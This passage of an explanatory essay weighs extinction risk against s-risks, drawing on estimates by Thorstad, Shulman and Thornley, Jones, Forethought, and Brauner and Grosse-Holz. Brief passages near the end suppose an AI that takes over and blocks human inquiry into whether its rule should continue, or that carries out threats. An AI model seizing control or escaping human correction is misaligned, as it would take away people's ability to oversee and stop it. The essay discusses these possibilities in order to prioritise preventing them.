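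If survival would mean 25 billion future lives, raising the chance of survival by one in 60 would add about 400 million lives on average, before allowing for later risks, which is well short of astronomical. A smaller population would also make wars and famines more important relative to extinction, because losing many potential parents could shrink all later generations.

Some people expect groups with large families to make up a growing share of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that many children don't keep their parents' customs. He also doubts that technology will make people want more children, since washing machines and shorter working hours did not. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will grow to fill the Earth. But a projection of steady decline over two thousand years assumes that nobody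 reverses it in that time, and it leaves out digital minds, which people could copy.

Tarsney starts from the opposite extreme. He compares spending a million dollars on health work that produces 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that after that, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction is then the better choice if the long-run risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad slows the expansion by assuming that settlers develop each planet for a thousand years before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%. A risk of one in six is above both thresholds, and a later risk of 1 in 10,000 is below both.

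### Whether the unborn count as a loss

Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, even though the death tolls are similar, because extinction also prevents all later generations. Others have added that it would end every culture and leave everything people were working towards unfinished.

The astronomical calculations depend on a stronger claim, that each additional happy life makes the world better by roughly the same amount. Many people reject this claim because they think that creating happy people is neither good nor bad, although making existing people happy is good. On that view, nobody suffers a loss by never being born, and extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. The number of future lives then doesn't affect the value of reducing extinction risk, whatever happens to that risk after this century.

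Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, reports that Greaves and MacAskill have a second argument for people who hold this view. Even if adding people isn't good in itself, a large population may exist anyway, and actions today could improve its members' lives. This is a reason to prevent a lasting dystopia, but it doesn't justify spending a large sum to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave no such population.

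The value of reducing risk also depends on how much weight future lives get. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that an outcome is equally important whenever it happens. Someone who discounts welfare by 2% a year merely because it comes later would give a life 500 years from now about 1/20,000 of the weight of a life today. Many philosophers reject such discounting, as the Stern Review's team did. Even without it, a persistent existential risk similarly lowers the expected value of later lives, because they are less likely to exist.

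### Knowing which way an action pushes

Using the formula also requires knowing whether an action lowers the risk. Governments might slow AI development to gain time for safety research, but let a more reckless country take the lead. Shulman and Thornley recommend several nuclear policies in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, but admit that experts disagree about their likely effects.

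If an action has a 55% chance of cutting this century's risk by 10% and a 45% chance of raising it by 10%, the expected cut is 1%. In the worked example, this lowers the action's value from 167v to about 17v. If the chances are equal, the action's expected value is zero, however large the future is. Better evidence about how policies work could therefore matter as much as better estimates of the risk.

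### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Supporters of the astronomical argument often say that these corrections can't matter because the numbers are so large. The forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that a credence of 1 in 10^16 in a future with 10^56 people is enough for an expected 10^40 people. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that Thorstad removes only a few powers of ten from an estimate that could lose dozens and still support the argument.

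A constant 20% risk per century gives a larger reduction. Thorstad's adjustment then lowers the estimate for a settled Milky Way from 10^36 lives to 4 × 10^25. The result is still huge because he spreads the population evenly over time, as if the galaxy were already full, which he does to be generous to his opponents. But Bentham's Bulldog is right that a small credence in a safer future would restore most of the value.

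The drawback is that the least credible possibilities determine the whole result. Suppose someone can either save a million lives for certain or take a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30. The gamble saves ten billion lives on average, but it almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous gains override everything else. People also cannot distinguish a credence of 1 in 10^16 from one of 1 in 10^26 by reflection, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of ten billion. If the prospect of 10^56 future people justifies a policy, a slightly less far-fetched scenario with 10^80 people could justify abandoning it.

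One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. If ten billion people could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred billion, together they would reduce it by ten percentage points, but this rule would give each of them a reason to do nothing. A better rule would apply the threshold to the whole effort instead of to each person's share.

Objections to fanaticism don't automatically defeat the case for preventing extinction. In the worked example, the risk is one in six and the whole effort raises the chance of survival by one in 60. Neither probability is tiny, nor is a one-in-ten credence that the danger will pass. The objections are strongest against arguments that depend on 10^52 future lives or on reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and those arguments add little for anyone who already accepts the less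 extreme numbers.

### Counting only people alive today

Governments can find prevention worthwhile without settling any of this. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* notes that a 3% chance of losing ten billion people amounts to 300 million expected deaths.

Shulman and Thornley applied the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They considered catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and used Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered disease and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

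They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and research on AI safety. They assume these measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and after discounting at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive. On what they consider more realistic assumptions, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

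How high the risk must be for the measures to break even depends on the assumptions. If the measures always remove the same share of the risk, they break even at about 1.1% a decade in the cautious version and about 0.09% in the more realistic one. The superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.13% a decade, which falls between the two. It would be somewhat higher if it included disasters that kill 5 billion people without causing extinction.

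The 1.85% is probably too high for this purpose. Ord's 10% for AI includes futures in which people lose control but stay alive, but Shulman and Thornley treat the full 10% as a risk of mass death. They also assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. Their case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

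*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), estimates how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safe. In its model, people weigh consumption now against their own chance of survival and give no weight to future generations. The central case has a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. If a life is worth $10 million, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for the decade. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its income during Covid, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

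At a risk of 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero. With Jones's other central values unchanged, it reaches zero at a risk of about 0.24%. Below that threshold, people would benefit more from consuming even the first dollar than from spending it on safety. Published estimates of the risk from AI fall on both sides of the threshold. The table shows the results of spreading each estimate evenly over time and putting it into Jones's model.

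| Estimate of the risk from AI | Risk per decade | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, 0.38% for extinction by 2100 | 0.05% | Nothing |
| AI experts in 2022, 3% for extinction by 2100 | 0.39% | About 5.6% of national income |
| Ord, 10% within a century, if all of it were extinction | 1.05% | About 16% of national income |

The least certain input is how much the spending would reduce the risk. When Jones drew the main inputs at random from wide ranges 10 million times, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In most of those runs, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the central estimate of the best amount from 15.8% to 29.5%.

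If these calculations already justify much more spending than governments now undertake, the astronomical argument may be unnecessary. Shulman and Thornley think acting on it would also require too much sacrifice from people now alive. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They expect policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much. Governments could still build some refuges that mainly benefit later generations, if people now alive are willing to pay for them.

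Counting only present people can also favour taking risks. Everyone alive today will die eventually, so a technology that might greatly extend their lives could be worth a substantial chance of killing them all. In earlier work on whether to develop AI, Jones found that people who care only about themselves may accept quite a large risk of extinction if AI lowers death rates from other causes. Someone who counts future generations should usually be more willing to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would do them little harm.

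## Weighing an unlikely terrible future against likelier extinction

A lasting terrible future is probably much less likely than extinction, but it would also be worse. If it were enough worse, that would make up for its lower probability.

### The break-even point

Let a good long future be worth V and extinction be worth zero. A lasting terrible future then has a negative value, −D. Extinction loses V. A terrible future loses V + D, because the good future disappears and the suffering comes on top. The expected losses are

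p(extinction) × V and p(terrible future) × (V + D)

and they are equal when

D/V = p(extinction) / p(terrible future) − 1

If extinction has a 10% chance and a terrible future 0.1%, the break-even point is D = 99V, meaning the terrible future would have to be 99 times as bad as the good one is good. Only the ratio of the probabilities matters, so someone who thinks a terrible future is a tenth as likely as extinction gets D = 9V whether they put extinction at 1% or 20%.

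| Chance of extinction | Chance of a terrible future | Break-even value of D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (illustration) | 0.1% (illustration) | 99V |
| 1% (superforecasters) | 1 in 330 (Clare's revised figure for stable totalitarianism) | About 2V |
| 1% (superforecasters) | 1 in 33,000 (Clare's original figure) | About 330V |

When Clare revised three guesses, the break-even point fell from about 330V to about 2V. The last two rows also compare unlike things, because Clare's figures cover different periods from the superforecasters', include bearable dictatorships, and leave out any mass suffering that AI systems might cause without a dictator.

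Two risks with equal expected losses are equally important to work on only if the same effort reduces both by the same proportion. If the probability of a terrible future is ten times harder to reduce proportionally, the 99V in the first row becomes 999V. But if the same effort reduces both risks by the same number of percentage points, preventing the terrible future is always worth more, since V + D is greater than V. In his 2017 talk, Max Daniel therefore rejected the argument that s-risks must come first because they are the worst risks.

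### How much worse than extinction

In its essays on better futures, Forethought measures the value of a future by asking which gambles against extinction would be worth taking. D can be measured the same way. Suppose someone must choose between certain extinction and a gamble with a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a terrible one. If they find the two equally good, they are setting D at 99V, and if they prefer extinction, they are setting it higher.

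D can rival V only if the terrible future lasts about as long and spreads about as far as the good one would have, or if suffering carries enormous moral weight. Ten billion people living well for a billion years would live a million times as many years as ten billion people under a thousand-year tyranny. Even if a miserable year counted a hundred times as much as a happy one, D would be only a ten-thousandth of V. The gap is far wider if a good future means settling space, because Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

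For two futures of the same size, D/V depends on how a miserable life compares with a happy one. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, D equals V, and a terrible future matters as much as extinction only if it is at least half as likely. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several of these and related views, which affect the ratio very differently.

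| Moral view | D/V for futures of equal size |
|---|---|
| Equally intense happiness and suffering count equally | About 1 |
| Suffering counts k times as much | About k |
| Extra happy lives add less and less value, but extra miserable lives are always equally bad | Grows with the size of the futures |
| Creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral | Very large, because V includes little beyond the welfare of people who will exist anyway |
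| No amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering | No finite value |

On the last view, the terrible future matters more than extinction at any probability above zero. The same is true of any future that contains some extreme suffering, however well everyone else lives. The third view can be almost as strict. Forethought worked through a version in which the value of good things approaches a ceiling, the disvalue of bad things has no limit, and the two are counted separately. In a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars, a single star's worth of bad things would make the future less than half as good as the best possible one.

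One argument for the strictest view is that the alternatives permit horrifying trades. If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, then a world with billions of people in agony and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller world in which everyone flourishes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering a hundred times the weight doesn't avoid it, since a hundred times as many barely happy lives would outweigh the suffering again. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center's guide to s-risks, considers this a reason for a stronger suffering-focused view. But Arrhenius also proved that no theory about the value of populations can satisfy a short list of principles that all seem hard to deny. Since every theory has some repugnant implication, the Very Repugnant Conclusion can't settle which view is right.

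Another argument appeals to what people would choose for themselves. Many would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness they were promised afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, points out that people routinely accept tiny risks of horrible things. Walking to a shop may slightly raise the chance of being kidnapped and tortured, and if nothing could outweigh torture, nobody should go. Aaron Bergman, who defends the refusal, replies that people reason badly about tiny probabilities, so their trips to the shop are weak evidence of what is rational. That is a fair point, but a view that rules out ordinary errands still has a serious problem. Giving torture a very large but finite weight would explain both why people refuse the week of torture and why they still walk to the shop.

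Averaging across moral views doesn't produce a reliable number either. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to equal weighting and 10% to a view on which suffering counts a thousand times as much. If a good future is worth the same on both views, the average D is about 101V, just enough to put the terrible future first in the 10% against 0.1% example. If instead a terrible future is equally bad on both views, V is a thousand times smaller on the second, and the average D is only about 1.1 times the average V. Philosophers don't agree on how to choose between these scales. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues more modestly that most moral views support preventing severe suffering but differ on what is positively good. This is a reason to put some effort into reducing s-risks, but it can't be used to work out how much.

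### Whether survival is good on average

The calculation so far assumes that humanity gets a good future if it avoids both disasters. In the 10% against 0.1% example, that leaves an 89.9% chance of V, and survival is good on average as long as D is below 899V. Someone who puts D at 300V should worry more about the terrible future than about extinction, but still want humanity to survive.

Most real futures would lie somewhere between V and −D, and it isn't obvious that their average is above zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first tried to estimate it by imagining that today's world spreads through space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but factory-farmed animals probably have bad lives, and many small wild animals die painfully soon after birth. In their model, whether the total is positive depends on how much each animal counts, which nobody knows how to decide. The total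 is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives more weight to insects and other small creatures.

They put more trust in their argument about motives, that future people will probably want much of what we would want after careful thought. They concluded from it that settling space has negative expected value only for people who give suffering considerably more weight than happiness. Among views that judge the world by its inhabitants' welfare, they think a majority favour survival, but not an overwhelming one.

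Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that space may not stay empty if humans die out. Another species on Earth might build a civilisation, or aliens might arrive, and their values would probably be further from ours. This matters most to people who expect human settlement of space to be bad. On that view, if other settlers would be x times as bad and would come with probability p, human survival is the lesser evil only if p × x is greater than one.

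Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) guesses that another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation, and that aliens have about an even chance of settling this region if nobody from Earth does. If these guesses are independent and the new species would also settle space, p is at least 75%, and the other settlers would need to be only a third worse than humans. DiGiovanni answers that they would arrive millions or billions of years later and could reach less of the universe. It is also hard to say whether they would be worse at all, since humans are the only such civilisation anyone has studied. Some cite humanity's widening moral concern in its favour, and others cite genocide and factory farming against it.

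DiGiovanni mainly objects to the argument about motives. Future people could share our considered values and still create a great deal of suffering, because civilisations that spread will tend to be ones that value spreading life. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of suffering would not have foreseen factory farming. DiGiovanni also calculates that if there is a one in a million chance that humans will fill a million planets with wildlife, or run simulations on that scale, survival adds an Earth's worth of wild animal suffering on average. But the one in a million is only a supposition, and the calculation has the same problem as others that rely on tiny probabilities of vast outcomes.

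Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that humans would prevent more suffering than they caused, assuming that future people spend 40 times as much on aims we would endorse as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is at most 10, which is low enough to reverse the result, but neither number comes from data.

Konstantin Pilz, Aaron Bergman and colleagues wrote another response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, for a challenge that required them to argue against the piece. They listed many ways survival could go badly, including wars with aliens and cruelty to simulated beings for entertainment. Yet few of the five ended up rejecting the claim that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Three gave it credences of 85%, 55% and 50%, and a fourth gave 95% for reducing the risk from AI and 75% for other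 causes. Bergman gave only 30% for a hypothetical intervention that lowered extinction risk and changed nothing else, but 75% for the work people actually do, mainly because aligning AI also reduces s-risks.

The debate is about where to spend money and effort, and nobody in it recommends making extinction more likely. DiGiovanni lists strong reasons against doing so, even for someone who expects the future to be bad: it would betray people with other values, it could cause catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse world, and the pessimist might be wrong.

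### Improving the futures in which people survive

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, is more optimistic that the future will have positive value, but still doubts that survival should be the main goal. He thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that a surviving civilisation will probably achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing all the risk.

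The factor of 36 depends heavily on both inputs. It falls to 1.9 with a 65% chance of survival and futures half as good as they could be, and rises to 9,801 with a 99% chance of survival and futures 1% as good as they could be. It also assumes each problem is solved completely, and nobody is close to solving either.

A world that needs saving may also be worse than average. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If people avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% of the best on average, compared with 10% if the two worlds are weighted equally. Badly governed societies seem more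 likely to destroy themselves and less likely to flourish, though the correlation could run the other way for some risks.

Forethought assumes that the average surviving future has positive value, so this work can't settle whether survival is good. MacAskill says s-risks might be the top priority on some moral views, but he concentrates on making good futures better. How much terrible futures contribute to the shortfall depends again on D. If D equals the value of the best future, replacing a 0.3% chance of a terrible future with extinction raises the average by only 0.3 percentage points, and mediocre futures account for nearly all the loss. If D is a hundred times as large, the same change raises the average by 30 points.

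### Keeping the option to stop

People who can't tell whether the future will be good have another reason to prevent extinction. Extinction is irreversible, while a surviving civilisation can learn more and decide later whether to expand, or whether to continue at all. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later "option value".

The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people in a terrible future would probably be unable or unwilling to end it. A dictator who tortures his subjects won't hold a careful inquiry into whether his regime should exist, and an AI system that has taken over won't let humans hold one. If the people in charge were wise, kind and coordinated enough to end such a future, it probably wouldn't have become so bad.

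Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this objection, although they favour preventing extinction. To stop the settlement of space, our descendants would need good values, a better understanding of what settlement would bring, and enough control to keep every group from leaving. They would need all three at once, so a little progress on each would achieve nothing. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale, and the option to stay on Earth added 0.07.

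The objection is decisive against relying on option value to deal with permanent tyranny, but it is weaker when the suffering is unintended. A decent civilisation might run millions of digital workers for a century, discover that they could suffer, and stop. Lukas Gloor, quoted at length in the same forum post, still thinks option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important, partly because our descendants may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. But they would have to discover them in time to act on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that once separate civilisations have spread across space, the distances between them could make any common decision very hard to carry out.

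One reader of the post doubted that even thoughtful human rule would be safe, because many people approve of harsh retribution or would accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits. For someone with strongly suffering-focused views, humanity's freedom to choose is valuable only if humanity is likely to choose as that person would.

### Neglect and tractability

Far fewer people work on s-risks than on extinction. In 2017 Daniel knew of only one organisation in effective altruism that explicitly focused on s-risks, and he worked for it. When few people work on a problem, the best opportunities are less likely to be taken already, so extra effort should achieve more.

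Neglect can change the break-even point a lot. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same share of it. An extra dollar then removes ten times as large a share of a risk that receives a tenth of the funding. In the 10% against 0.1% example, if s-risks receive a tenth of the money that extinction does, the break-even D falls from 99V to 9V. If they receive a hundredth, it falls to zero, and the next dollar does more good when spent on preventing any future worse than extinction. Forethought guesses that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, though improving those futures includes much more than preventing s-risks.

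That calculation exaggerates the effect if people who have never heard of s-risks are already reducing them. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of reducing political polarisation, which might make s-risks less likely but which many people work on because they want better government. A problem may also be neglected because few people care about it, which makes it harder to get laws passed. Most people will support measures to keep themselves alive once they believe the danger is real. There is much less support for protecting the welfare of digital minds, and people who profit from using them may oppose it.

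The worst outcomes could be easier to prevent than extinction. Developers can rule out an AI takeover only by making AI systems reliably do what people want, which may require major scientific advances, but they may be able to prevent some of the worst s-risks just by keeping the systems from carrying out threats or wanting revenge. Daniel gives the toy example of an AI that always shuts itself down after a thousand years, which could still kill everyone but couldn't cause suffering forever. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that cruel human leaders may be easier to understand and obstruct than an advanced AI. These suggestions are plausible but untested. If a safeguard turns out to be easy, developers may well adopt it without help from people who worry about s-risks.

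Attempts to reduce s-risks can also backfire. Helping humanity settle space would let people relieve natural suffering on other planets, but also let them cause more suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that ordinary work on aligning AI reliably reduces s-risks, because better control of AI could also help a dictator. It prefers research on how AI systems with different goals can avoid destructive conflicts. Bergman's estimates rest on the more hopeful view that alignment reduces both extinction risk and s-risks.

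Work to prevent extinction often has other benefits. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that it tends to promote international cooperation and to prevent lesser catastrophes, after which the survivors might build a crueller society. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), from a week-long online debate about these priorities, Peter Wildeford similarly argues that much practical work on catastrophes covers many dangers besides literal extinction, which is very hard to bring about. Building shelters comes closer to preventing extinction alone. Shelters make survival more likely but, as Daniel observes, do little to change the kind of future survivors have, so their long-run value depends almost entirely on whether that future is good. An agreement that prevents a war between great powers, by contrast, could appeal to both optimists and pessimists about the future.
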